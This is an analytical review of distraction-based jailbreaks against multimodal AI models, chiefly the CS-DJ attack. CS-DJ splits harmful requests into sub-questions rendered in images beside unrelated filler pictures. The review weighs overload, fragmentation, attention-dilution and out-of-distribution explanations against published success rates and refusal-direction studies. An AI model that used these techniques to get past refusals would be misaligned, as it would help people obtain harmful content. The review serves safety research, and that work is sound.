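# Distraction-based jailbreaks of multimodal AI models: query decomposition, visual clutter and the evidence on attention

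## How multimodal models read images and refuse harmful requests

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with such a request anyway. Many jailbreaks rely on persuasion or pretence, such as giving the model a role to play. A smaller group, aimed at multimodal models, breaks a request into pieces and places them in a crowded image. The best-known example is Contrasting Subimage Distraction Jailbreaking (CS-DJ). *Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presented it together with a "Distraction Hypothesis", the claim that complex visual input burdens a model and so weakens its defences. Judging this claim about the model's internal workings takes some knowledge of how a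 model processes images and where its refusals come from.

### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. An image has to become a sequence of similar vectors before a language model can use it. The usual method goes back to Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, who cut each image into square patches and multiplied the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix, which gave one vector per patch. They added numbers that mark the patch's position and fed the sequence to a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels, with patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels, gives

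$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. In a multimodal model this network is the vision encoder, and a small connecting network converts its output into vectors of the size the language model expects.

Google's Gemma 3, for example, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, producing a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches. It then averages neighbouring patches until 256 image tokens remain, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the source of these figures. Other designs keep more detail. LLaVA-OneVision-7B uses 729 tokens for an image of 384 by 384 pixels, according to *CoVeR* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-VL accepts images of varying size and merges each two-by-two block of encoder outputs into one token, so larger images produce more tokens, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The language model then handles image tokens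 much as it handles words. In Qwen2.5-VL, the previous version, the patch vectors enter the context like the vector of any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

Writing inside a picture, such as a photographed shopping list, reaches the language model as image tokens, and the model has to recover the words from them. In these models, the number of image tokens depends on the picture's dimensions and not on what it shows, so a blank sheet and a crowded collage of the same size produce the same number. If clutter burdens a model, it must therefore do so through the variety of the tokens or the work of interpreting them. Not every image token carries information about the image. In the models examined in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), about 40% of image tokens stayed nearly the same whatever the picture was.

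### CLIP and the similarity of pictures and texts

Many vision encoders descend from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that place their outputs in one shared space, so that a picture of a cat and the words "a photo of a cat" land close together. Training uses batches of captioned images. For a batch of $n$ pairs, the objective raises the similarity of the $n$ matching pairs and lowers that of all the mismatched ones. The measure of similarity, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) sets out, is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

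$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert \, \lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If both vectors have length one, the squared distance between them is $2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, so the distance grows as the cosine falls.

Researchers also use CLIP to measure how closely a picture relates to a text, and CS-DJ selects its unrelated pictures this way. These measurements reflect how CLIP represents pictures and texts. A commercial model with a different encoder may represent them differently, and outsiders cannot check whether it does.

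### What an attention weight is, and what it is not

Attention is the operation through which one token draws on others. In the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, the model computes three vectors from each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that token $i$ places on token $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

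where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The function that turns the raw scores into weights is the softmax. The sum stops at $i$ because a token in a language model cannot draw on later ones. Token $i$ then receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. A model repeats this in several parallel "heads" in each layer, and a current model has dozens of layers. Anyone who reports a single figure for the attention a model pays to a picture has therefore averaged over heads, layers and tokens. The attention share of a group of tokens is the fraction of the attention weight that falls on the group.

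The weights for each token $i$ add up to one, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. If one token has a score of 2 and ten others have a score of 0, the first gets about 42% of the weight. With a hundred others at 0, it gets about 7%. This dilution is the simplest thing "dispersed attention" could mean. It is not inevitable, because a score of 4.3 would restore the 42%, and trained models produce far sharper contrasts than that. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found image tokens that received more than a thousand times the weight an even spread would give them.

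Those same tokens show why a weight is a poor measure of influence. A token contributes its weight multiplied by its value, so a heavy weight on a tiny value changes little. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had already noticed that certain image tokens, which they called visual attention sinks, attract high weights whatever the text is about, and that removing them hardly affects the answers. Zhang and colleagues looked for sinks in ten models, and in seven a few sinks held between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image. Four of the seven use ordinary attention in every layer. In those four, at the layer where the sinks were strongest, they held 29% to 77% of the in-image attention but supplied 3% to 16% of the attention output. Cancelling their pull changed accuracy by three points at most. The three Gemma-4 models, by contrast, use the content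 of their sinks, and the same edit altered their output.

Researchers had already disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that classify and answer questions about text, and found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. They could also substitute very different weights and get the same output. In one negative film review, the original weights favoured the word "waste" and the substitutes favoured "was", but the verdict did not change. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that nobody had trained a model to produce the substitute weights. When they trained such models, the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. In their view, attention offers an explanation of an output, though not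 the only one. Both papers studied recurrent networks, an older design, so their results are only a caution about today's models.

Showing that a harmful question gets less attention when clutter surrounds it would therefore not prove that the drop in attention makes the jailbreak work, since the drop could be a side effect. A better test is to block the attention between chosen tokens and see whether the output changes. But if the output barely changes, the blocked path may have been unimportant, or other paths may have compensated, as *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out. Newer architectures can also have layers that the softmax formula does not describe. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), Qwen3.5 has three layers of "linear attention", which needs less computation, for every layer of full attention.

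### Where refusal comes from

Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then fine-tune them on example conversations and on human judgements of which answers are better, until the models follow ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that the model uses for everything else. The model has no separate module for deciding whether to refuse a request.

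Providers may add safety modules around the model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, describes filters that screen the input before it reaches the model and filters that block or rewrite the model's answer. Developers can also put safety instructions in the system prompt, a text that precedes the user's conversation. These safeguards matter most for a closed-source model, which people can reach only through its provider's service, so outsiders see its answers but not its internal workings. They may be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter.

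With an open model, researchers can look for refusal in the activations, the vectors that the network computes on its way to an answer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens that follow the instruction, just before the answer starts. For each layer and position they averaged the two sets and subtracted:

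$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

If an activation had only two entries, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful and (1, 1) for harmless instructions, $r$ would be (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first entry. The procedure yields one candidate for each layer and position. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a further set of instructions while disturbing the model least. This is the refusal direction, along which the activations for refused and accepted requests differ.

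A difference between averages could be incidental, so Arditi and colleagues tested whether changing the activations along $r$ affected refusal in 13 open text-only chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the component along $r$ sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding $r$ made the models refuse harmless requests as well. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous. These results are causal evidence that $r$ affects refusal, which is much stronger evidence than a map of attention weights can provide by itself.

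A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), reports separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, with safety refusals closer to one another than to other kinds, such as refusals over an unclear question. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), separated a harmfulness direction, which appears at the instruction itself, from the refusal direction, which appears after it. They found that some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the activations still indicated that the request was harmful. In an open model, researchers can therefore tell whether the model failed to represent the request as harmful or did so and answered anyway. A distraction-based explanation seems to require the first.

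### Judges and success rates

Counting jailbreaks requires someone or something to decide what counts as one. Xu and colleagues give a formal version. An attacker turns a harmful request $P$ into a new input $T(P)$, the model gives a response $R$, and a judge decides whether $R$ fulfils the intent of $P$. The judge, which may be a person or a model, compares the response with the original request and does not see $T(P)$, since the disguised input may look nothing like the request. The attack success rate is the share of $n$ harmful requests for which the judge rules that the model complied:

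$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{Judge}(R_i, P_i) = \text{true}\right]$$

Some papers also report an ensemble success rate, the share of requests for which at least one of several attempts succeeded. It cannot be lower than the rate for any one of those attempts.

The choice of judge can change these success rates considerably. The simplest method searches the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts everything else as success. Arditi and colleagues used it but added a classifier model that checks for unsafe content, because an answer without an apology may still be incoherent or harmless. If 70 of 100 requests get answers with no apology, but 30 of those answers contain only generalities, phrase matching gives a success rate of 70% and a judge that checks the content gives 40%. This problem especially affects attacks that break a request into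 fragments, since a model can answer every fragment harmlessly. Xu and colleagues also object that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit quite different weaknesses, so a high rate does not show why an attack works.

### Earlier attacks through images

Yang and colleagues start from the idea of an out-of-distribution input, which here means one unlike the examples used in the model's safety training. If a model learns to refuse from examples, it may fail to refuse harmful inputs that are very different from them. This is plausible but hard to verify for a closed-source model, because outsiders have not seen its training data. The explanation also risks being circular if the main evidence that an input was out-of-distribution is that the attack succeeded.

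Earlier image attacks can be sorted into two families. In one, the attacker makes small changes to a picture's pixels that a person may not notice. The attacker chooses these changes using the model's gradients, which indicate how each pixel affects the output. This requires access to the model's internals, or to a substitute model similar enough that the same changes work on both, which limits the method's use against closed-source models.

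The other family of attacks puts the harmful content in the image. FigStep (2023) writes a request inside an image, which tests whether refusal learned on typed text extends to text in pictures. MM-SafetyBench (2023), a set of test cases, pairs questions with related images. Hades uses an image generator to produce a harmful scene, strengthens its effect through optimisation, and sends the image with text. Attackers can use such images without access to the target model's internals.

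Yang and colleagues doubt that this second approach takes a model far from its training data, because large models are trained on so many images that a generated scene is seldom unfamiliar. They also suspect that a single picture resembling the request makes the harm easier to detect. Their own attack therefore fills much of the image with pictures chosen to be as unrelated to the request as possible.

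## The hypothesis that overload, not persuasion, defeats refusal

Yang and colleagues' Distraction Hypothesis is that complex images in the input increase "token complexity/diversity", which raises the processing burden on the model. They propose that this overload can weaken the model's defences, making unintended outputs more likely and jailbreaks more effective. In their main experiments, the researchers varied the images and counted the harmful answers. Because they worked with closed-source models, they could not observe the processing burden or the defences directly.

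### Persuading a model and overloading it

Suppose a hotel's chatbot has instructions not to reveal guests' room numbers. One user claims to be the night manager and says there is an emergency, which gives the chatbot a reason to break the rule. Another asks for a guest's room number in the middle of twenty questions about parking, breakfast and the pool, hoping the chatbot will answer without applying the rule.

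Persuasive jailbreaks resemble the manager's approach. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) draws on research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing to catalogue them. Its list includes logical and emotional appeals and endorsements by experts or authorities. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, sorts jailbreaks into seven families and separates persuasion and role play from "cognitive overload", which covers irrelevant instructions, requests split into fragments, and very long prompts. Unusual spellings and encodings form another family, because the researchers attribute their success to distance from the safety training data. Yang and colleagues treat overload and distance from the training data as one explanation. The classification in *Guarding the Guardrails* describes how attackers write their prompts but does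 not establish what happens inside the model.

Images can persuade too. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired harmful requests with different pictures and compared the results with those for no picture. A picture of an authorization document raised the attack success rate by 12.96 percentage points, and an identity credential raised it by 10.47. A blank image added 2.19 points, while visual noise and a nature photograph each added less than one. These plain images were not collages, so the comparison does not rule out an effect of clutter. It does show that an image can weaken refusal through its meaning, without being complex. In one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, harm-related words also received less attention at a key layer when the picture showed an authorization document than when it showed something dangerous, so a drop in attention to these words can occur without overload.

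CS-DJ itself uses some pretence. Part of the text that accompanies its composite image sets a scene for the model, and Yang and colleagues found that adding this part raised the success rate against GPT-4o.

To help tell persuasion from overload in an open model, researchers could use the separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which *HARC* (2026) also reports in certain layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A persuaded model should show a strong harmfulness signal and a weak refusal signal, while an overloaded model should show little of either if it fails to detect the harm.

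### The text-only precursors

The idea of jailbreaking by overload came from work on text. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Overload*, took it from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller introduced in 1988. According to the theory, people learn and reason less well when a task demands more than their limited working memory can hold. Xu and colleagues proposed that complex prompts could overload language models in a similar way. They translated harmful questions into other languages, replaced sensitive words with neutral ones, and asked models to explain how a fictional defendant might have won an acquittal. On 520 harmful instructions, the fictional-defendant prompt raised the attack success rate from 0% to 88.3% for ChatGPT, but only to 5.0% for Llama-2-7B. The researchers counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which can inflate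 the rate.

These experiments did not measure load. Replacing one word hardly makes a request more demanding, and the researchers suspected that some models recognise harmful requests mainly by the words they contain. The fictional defendant is a pretence similar to what Giarrusso and colleagues call fictional framing.

The language experiments come closer to testing the overload hypothesis. Several models complied more often the more a language's word order differed from that of English. Overload could explain this, but so could safety training that took place mostly in English. Xu and colleagues also tried conversations that switched language halfway. The models usually refused a harmful question in English that followed a harmless exchange in another language, although the switch should have added load. They complied more often with a harmful question in another language when it followed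 a harmless exchange in English than when it was asked alone. Switching may therefore increase compliance somewhat, but the language of the harmful question appears to matter more.

In *Cognitive Overload Attack*, Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi (2024) tried to vary the load itself by having models do irrelevant tasks before answering a question and combining those tasks into increasingly demanding sets. In a harmless trial, the models wrote code to draw an owl, and the drawings got worse as the tasks accumulated. Answers to 100 ordinary questions also got worse. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot measure the load exactly, because they do not know how difficult a given task is for a model. Even so, these trials offer evidence of overload that does not depend on whether a jailbreak succeeded. Xu and colleagues had no such evidence.

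They attribute the failures to competition between safety training and pretraining knowledge for the model's limited working memory. When little is left, the model relies on pretraining knowledge because it takes less effort to use. They add that safety training may not extend to everything a model can do. If that is enough to explain the failures, there is no need to invoke working memory.

The attack's success totals overstate the evidence for overload. For each of 232 harmful questions, Upadhayay and colleagues started at the lowest of six load levels and moved up only if the attack failed, so the running total of successes could never fall. Claude 3 Opus complied with 213 of the questions at the lowest level, so extra load could account for few of its successes. GPT-4 complied with 115 at the lowest level, none of the 38 that remained at the fifth, and 17 of those 38 at the sixth. Gemini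 1.5 Pro's results fit the theory better at first. The share of remaining questions with which it complied rose from 13% at the first level to 55% at the fourth, then dropped to zero at the fifth. These shares are hard to compare, however, because the attack had already failed on the questions left at each later level.

The researchers also disguised the harmful question at every level, so the results cannot separate the effect of the chores from that of the disguise. All six levels failed against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reached a 53% success rate, on a different set of questions, only after changing both the chores and the disguise.

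### How far the analogy with human memory goes

Human working memory holds about seven items by a classic estimate, but a transformer has no comparable store that fills up as it processes input. With ordinary attention, earlier tokens remain available as long as they fit in the context, and one composite image takes up only a small part of current models' context. Clutter does not add tokens to an image of a given size, so the "processing burden" in the Distraction Hypothesis must mean something other than extra computation, such as interference between tokens when the model combines them.

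Irrelevant material can interfere with a model's reasoning. In *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, Adapala (2025) added irrelevant text to a set of multi-step questions while keeping their difficulty constant. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85% of the questions correctly without the extra text, and its accuracy fell as more was added. Two smaller models scored zero even without the extra text, so their results provide no evidence about load. The experiment tested reasoning, not refusal, and a model might lose one before the other.

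Adapala also warns against equating human and machine cognition, and notes the criticism that cognitive load theory can become unfalsifiable because its supporters can explain results after the fact. For example, Xu and colleagues tested a defence that added an instruction to watch for unsafe content, which they compared to closing one's eyes to shut out distractions. The instruction lowered the success rate of the fictional-defendant attack from 88.3% to 61.7% on ChatGPT but raised it from 50.2% to 74.1% on Vicuna-7B. This difference could be explained afterwards by saying that the instruction reduced ChatGPT's load and increased Vicuna-7B's, but nobody could have predicted it that way without a measure of load.

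The analogy also does not explain why safety should fail first. People under too much load tend to do worse at the whole task, but CS-DJ works only if the model can still read several questions in a crowded picture and give useful answers. Overload would have to prevent refusal while leaving enough capacity for reading, understanding and writing. Upadhayay and colleagues suggest that applying safety training takes more effort than recalling knowledge, but they did not measure the effort of either. Using the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found does not look especially demanding, although recognising the harm might be.

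### Four claims under one word

"Distraction" can refer to at least four different failures. Yang and colleagues say in a single sentence that they split up a request because the fragments distract the model's focus, create a "distributional shift" and obscure the original intent. All three claims could be true of the same attack, but each leads to different predictions, and a high success rate for the complete attack does not show which of them are true.

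If distraction works by exhausting a model's limited capacity, any sufficiently demanding task should weaken refusal, even a familiar one such as long arithmetic. The model should also answer harmless questions less well when they appear in the same crowded layout. Models that can handle more demanding input should withstand more clutter.

**Intent is fragmented, so that no part looks harmful.** Suppose a model has learned to refuse to help with surprise parties. Someone could ask when a friend is usually out, which neighbour has a spare key, and what kind of cake keeps overnight, without mentioning a party. If this is how CS-DJ works, success should depend on how innocent each part looks, the filler pictures should be unnecessary, and typed questions should work about as well as questions in an image. But in the examples Yang and colleagues print, most of the sub-questions still name the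 forbidden act or plainly allude to it, so fragmentation alone explains those cases poorly.

**Attention to harmful tokens is diluted.** This claim follows from the softmax. Suppose that $K$ harmful tokens each have a score $g$ above that of $N$ other tokens. Their attention share is

$$s = \frac{K e^{g}}{K e^{g} + N}$$

With 20 harmful tokens and a score gap of 2, $K e^{g}$ is about 148. If there are 200 other tokens, the harmful ones receive 148/348, or about 42%, of the attention. If there are 2,000 other tokens, they receive 148/2,148, or about 7%.

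The formula includes the number of other tokens but not what they represent. Pure dilution therefore predicts that random noise works as well as photographs if the tiles are the same size and so yield as many tokens. When Yang and colleagues tried this, noise worked hardly better than no filler, which is evidence against pure dilution.

A defender of the claim could reply that photographs attract higher attention scores than noise. If each of the 2,000 other tokens scored 1 point higher, the harmful tokens' share of attention would fall from 7% to about 3%. This reply is reasonable, but it means the number of tokens no longer explains the difference. To support it, someone would have to measure the scores in an open model and show that the loss of attention caused the failure to refuse.

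How thinly attention spreads over longer inputs also depends on the scores. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, every item's weight shrinks roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of items. But wider gaps between the scores can compensate. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) shows this in a task with tables of cards by lowering the "temperature", a number that divides the scores before the softmax, to widen the gaps. The best fixed temperature for 8 cards failed from 48 cards onwards. Lowering the temperature as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs grew gave correct results at every size tested, up to 364 cards. Whether a particular multimodal model keeps its attention sharp enough in a crowded image therefore has to be tested.

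**The input is unlike the safety training data.** If this is why refusal fails, a simple picture in an unfamiliar format should defeat it, while a crowded picture of a familiar kind should not. Further safety training on collages should restore refusal for collages, even if the model gets no better at handling complex input. Xu and colleagues' results with other languages fit this explanation at least as well as they fit overload.

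### When an input counts as out-of-distribution

To test the claim about unfamiliar input, researchers need a way to decide which inputs are unfamiliar. In the supplement to their paper, Yang and colleagues propose a definition. An input $x$ is "semantic out-of-distribution" if the model's output $f(x)$ belongs to a set $C$ of undesired outputs:

$$f(x) \in C$$

The set includes harmful content, off-topic answers and unjustified refusals. The researchers say they follow methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs in image classification. In that field, however, an input usually counts as out-of-distribution because of what it shows. A picture of a zebra is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, whatever label the classifier gives it.

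Defining novelty by the output makes the explanation circular. A collage is supposed to have got a model to produce harmful content because the collage was semantically out-of-distribution, but the evidence that it was out-of-distribution is that the model produced harmful content. Every successful jailbreak meets this definition, so none could count against the explanation.

The definition also has odd consequences. If an overcautious model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, that everyday question counts as out-of-distribution. If a model gives a harmful answer to a collage on one attempt and properly refuses on the next, the collage is out-of-distribution only the first time.

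The argument is no longer circular if researchers measure novelty without looking at the model's output. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly measure how far an input is out-of-distribution for a closed-source model, so they estimate it with Distraction Distance, the sum of distances between the CLIP vectors of the request and the filler images. An experimenter can calculate this before sending anything to the model, but it compares the images only with one another and with the request, not with the safety training data. Nine very different photographs would have a large Distraction Distance even if the developers had trained the model on thousands of similar collages. Yang and colleagues describe the theory as "still in development" and in need of refinement.

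A more direct measure would compare each input with the examples used in safety training. Researchers could do this with a model whose training data they know or one they train themselves. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) instead measured the variety of pixel values in each image, its compressed file size and its CLIP similarity to the request, all before querying any model. They attributed a change in success to one property only if no other measured property had changed. None of these properties measures distance from the training data, but the model's answers cannot affect them, so a hypothesis about visual complexity can fail the test. The study's results do not confirm that complexity makes the attack succeed.

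## Splitting a request into sub-questions

CS-DJ starts by breaking a request into pieces. A small open language model, the helper, receives the original request $Q$ and writes $m$ sub-questions, each covering one aspect of the request or one step towards it. Yang and colleagues write this as

$$\{Q_s^{(1)}, \dots, Q_s^{(m)}\} = \mathcal{G}(Q)$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the helper. A program turns each sub-question into a small picture of text, a question tile, and joins the tiles into one composite image. The typed text that accompanies the image asks the target model to deal with all the sub-questions together, without stating the original request.

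Suppose a cooking chatbot is told not to help with desserts, and someone wants to make tiramisu. The chatbot refuses the typed request because it names a dessert. A helper might split the request into three questions: how to whip mascarpone with egg yolks, how long to dip sponge biscuits in coffee, and how long a layered dish must chill before it sets. None of these questions mentions a dessert, but together the answers give most of the recipe.

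The idea is older than CS-DJ. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of longer conversations with language models, describes text-only jailbreaks that divide a harmful prompt into less malicious pieces and spread them over several turns. The model's answers look acceptable until the last turn, when the pieces are combined. CS-DJ instead delivers all the pieces in one turn, as pictures. Yang and colleagues expect the pictures to make it harder for the model to link the pieces and recognise a harmful pattern.

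### Success by number of sub-questions

Yang and colleagues tested what splitting contributes by sending GPT-4o 750 harmful requests, 150 in each of five categories, without the filler pictures. For comparison, they also sent images that showed each request whole.

| Text in the image | Attack success rate | Successes out of 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 3.20% | 24 |
| Three sub-questions | 18.80% | 141 |
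| Six sub-questions | 29.86% | 224 |
| Nine sub-questions | 27.46% | 206 |

The researchers ran each condition once. The first two increases are much too large to be due to chance, but the drop from six to nine sub-questions is only 18 requests out of 750, or 2.4 percentage points. That is about one standard error for two independent samples of this size, so two runs of the same condition could easily differ by that much.

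Yang and colleagues treat the drop as real and suggest three explanations, which they did not test. Nine sub-questions may make the task too complex for the model, the image encoder may misread some of them, or so many pieces may reveal the original intent. The first explanation complicates the Distraction Hypothesis, which would need to predict when a heavier burden will help the attack rather than hinder it.

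Adding sub-questions also made the image larger, so the ablation did not vary the number of questions alone. Part of the gain could also come from the judge, if it scored general answers to the sub-questions as harmful.

Splitting helped much more with some subjects than with others. With three sub-questions, the success rate was about 35% for privacy, 29% for financial requests and 22% for violence, but below 5% for self-harm and for harm to animals. Nine sub-questions raised the last two only to 7% and 5%. Every category had the same number of questions, so divided attention alone does not explain the difference. GPT-4o may have had stronger safety training on some subjects, or the pieces of some requests may have remained easier to recognise.

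### Whether it matters that the text is in an image

The 3.20% figure shows that turning a request into an image is not enough to get past GPT-4o's refusals. But Yang and colleagues did not test typed versions of the requests or sub-questions in this ablation, so the results cannot show whether the image helped or hindered the attack.

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues tested 313 harmful requests both as typed text and in images. GPT-4o complied with 1.3% of the typed requests and with none when an image showed the whole request as text, with or without other pictures around it. Under the full CS-DJ attack, it complied with 28%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 1% of the whole requests in images and 32% under CS-DJ. CS-DJ also adds filler pictures and its own accompanying text, so splitting may not account for the whole difference. Some models also comply with unsplit requests. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking,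 an open model, complied with 73% of the whole requests in images, which left CS-DJ little room to raise the rate. It rose to 84%.

For some models, putting text in an image makes a jailbreak less likely to succeed. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) compared typed and image versions of 1,000 prompts that already contained jailbreak attempts. GPT-4o complied with 36% of the typed prompts but with at most 8% of the images. Compliance fell from 47% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 85% to 76% for Mistral-Large-3, but stayed at about 48% for Qwen3-VL-4B. The cloud service's safety filters were turned off for the first three models, so the filters do not explain the declines.

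Some of these jailbreaks may stop working when they are converted from typed text to a picture. Nearly a quarter of the prompts contained strings that an algorithm had optimised as typed text, and a model may not read such strings exactly from a picture. The success rate of these prompts against GPT-4o fell from 76% to 5%. The rate for ordinary jailbreak prompts also fell, from 10% to 2%, so misread strings cannot be the whole explanation.

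Safety training on typed text seems to carry over to text in pictures. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models images containing harmful text, along with a neutral typed question. The models refused 62% to 100% of the time. For seven models, the refusal rate was within five percentage points of the rate for typed harmful requests. For the other three, it was 12 to 18 points lower. All ten refused harmful text in images more often than harmful pictures without text. The researchers conclude that reading the words in the picture reactivates the refusals the model learned from typed text.

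However, once a request has been split, putting the sub-questions in an image can make the attack much more likely to succeed. In *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a related attack that surrounds the sub-questions with unrelated questions instead of pictures. On three Qwen3-VL models, the attack succeeded with 12% to 20% of 750 requests when the questions were typed and 48% to 58% when they were in an image. The two versions put the questions in different orders, but an image version that kept the typed order still succeeded with 40% to 56%.

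Yang and colleagues could take this as support for their view that images make it harder to link the pieces. Alternatively, text in an image may trigger refusal slightly less strongly than typed text does. This would make little difference to a plainly harmful request, but it could determine whether the model answers a sub-question that is already borderline. The success rates do not show which explanation is right.

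### Divided attention or less suspicious pieces

Splitting could work by dividing the model's attention, as Yang and colleagues argue, or by making each piece look less harmful than the whole. The improvement from three to six sub-questions fits both explanations, since more sub-questions give the model more tasks and each can reveal less of the aim.

Adding distracting material without disguising the request can help separate the effect of distraction from that of disguise. Chen, Xu and colleagues did roughly this by placing the whole request among the same unrelated questions. The whole request succeeded only 9% to 22% of the time on the three Qwen3-VL models. Splitting it in two raised the rate to between 38% and 55%, and splitting it in three raised it to between 48% and 58%. The unrelated questions were present in every case, so the large gain must come from splitting the request. The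 comparison is not perfect, because the model probably had only one question to answer when the request was whole and two or three when it was split.

Chen, Xu and colleagues also tested the three sub-questions on their own. The largest model complied with 56.5% of these requests, about one percentage point less than when unrelated questions were added. Adding unrelated questions made more difference for the two smaller models, raising the success rate from 31% to 48% and from 27% to 53%. The researchers describe the attack as ineffective without unrelated questions, but their figures contradict this, most clearly for the largest model.

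The opposite test disguises the request without giving the model several things to attend to at once. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that AI agents refused harmful tasks much less often when each part went to a separate conversation with no shared history. A model that receives one part at a time has no combined input to spread its attention over, so splitting can defeat refusal without distraction.

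Distraction may still play a part in CS-DJ. The agents' tasks were typed, and the researchers tried to make every part look harmless, whereas CS-DJ's sub-questions often still point to the forbidden act. If CS-DJ works by disguise, these sub-questions must look milder than the original request. They might, because a question about a subject can seem less objectionable than a request for instructions. For instance, the cooking chatbot might explain why tiramisu holds its shape but refuse to write the recipe.

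The attention account has its own problem, because CS-DJ asks the model to answer the sub-questions together. A model too distracted to connect them should also struggle to combine the answers into a useful plan, although the answer to one sub-question may sometimes be harmful enough by itself.

### Staying on topic while looking unfamiliar

How a request is split may matter as much as the number of pieces. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Effective MLLM Jailbreaking Through Balanced On-Topicness and OOD-Intensity* that an attacker faces a trade-off. Pieces close to the original request tend to trigger refusal, while pieces far from it get answers that no longer serve the original aim. They propose four measures, two for the input and two for the answer.

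**On-topicness** compares the pieces with the original request. A language model that represents sentences as vectors processes the request $P_0$ and each piece. The score is the cosine similarity between the request's vector $e_{P_0}$ and the average vector of the pieces, $\bar{e}_D$:

$$\text{OT} = \cos(e_{P_0}, \bar{e}_D)$$

Averaging the pieces' vectors can hide how much each piece differs from the request. If the request has the vector (1, 0) and two pieces have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each piece has a similarity of 0.8 to the request. Their average, (0.8, 0), points in the same direction as the request, so its similarity is 1.

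**Out-of-distribution intensity** is meant to capture how unfamiliar the image is. Another multimodal model summarises the composite image in a short sentence, and the score is one minus the similarity between this summary $S$ and the request:

$$\text{OI} = 1 - \cos(e_{P_0}, e_S)$$

The formula measures how far the image appears to be from the subject of the request, which is less than its name suggests. Like Distraction Distance, it involves no comparison with the safety training data. A photograph of a beach would score high against the tiramisu request, although beach photographs are surely common in training data.

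**Harmfulness** uses OpenAI's moderation service, which scores a text in 11 categories of harm. If $h_r$ contains the scores for the answer and $h_{\text{ref}}$ those for the original request, the published formula is

$$\text{HS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_i h_{r,i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lvert h_{r,i} - h_{\text{ref},i}\rvert$$

The second term in Li and colleagues' formula grows when the answer and the request differ, although they say that a higher score means a more harmful answer that better matches the aim of the request. Suppose a request scores 0.8 in one category and 0 in the rest. An answer with identical category scores gets 0.4 overall, and so does a harmless answer with 0 in every category. An answer that scores 0.8 in the wrong category gets 1.2. The formula may contain a misprint, but if the researchers used it as published, their harmfulness figures are a poor guide to whether an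 answer served the attacker.

**Refusal rate**, the last measure, is the share of answers in which a small language model finds a refusal or a deflection.

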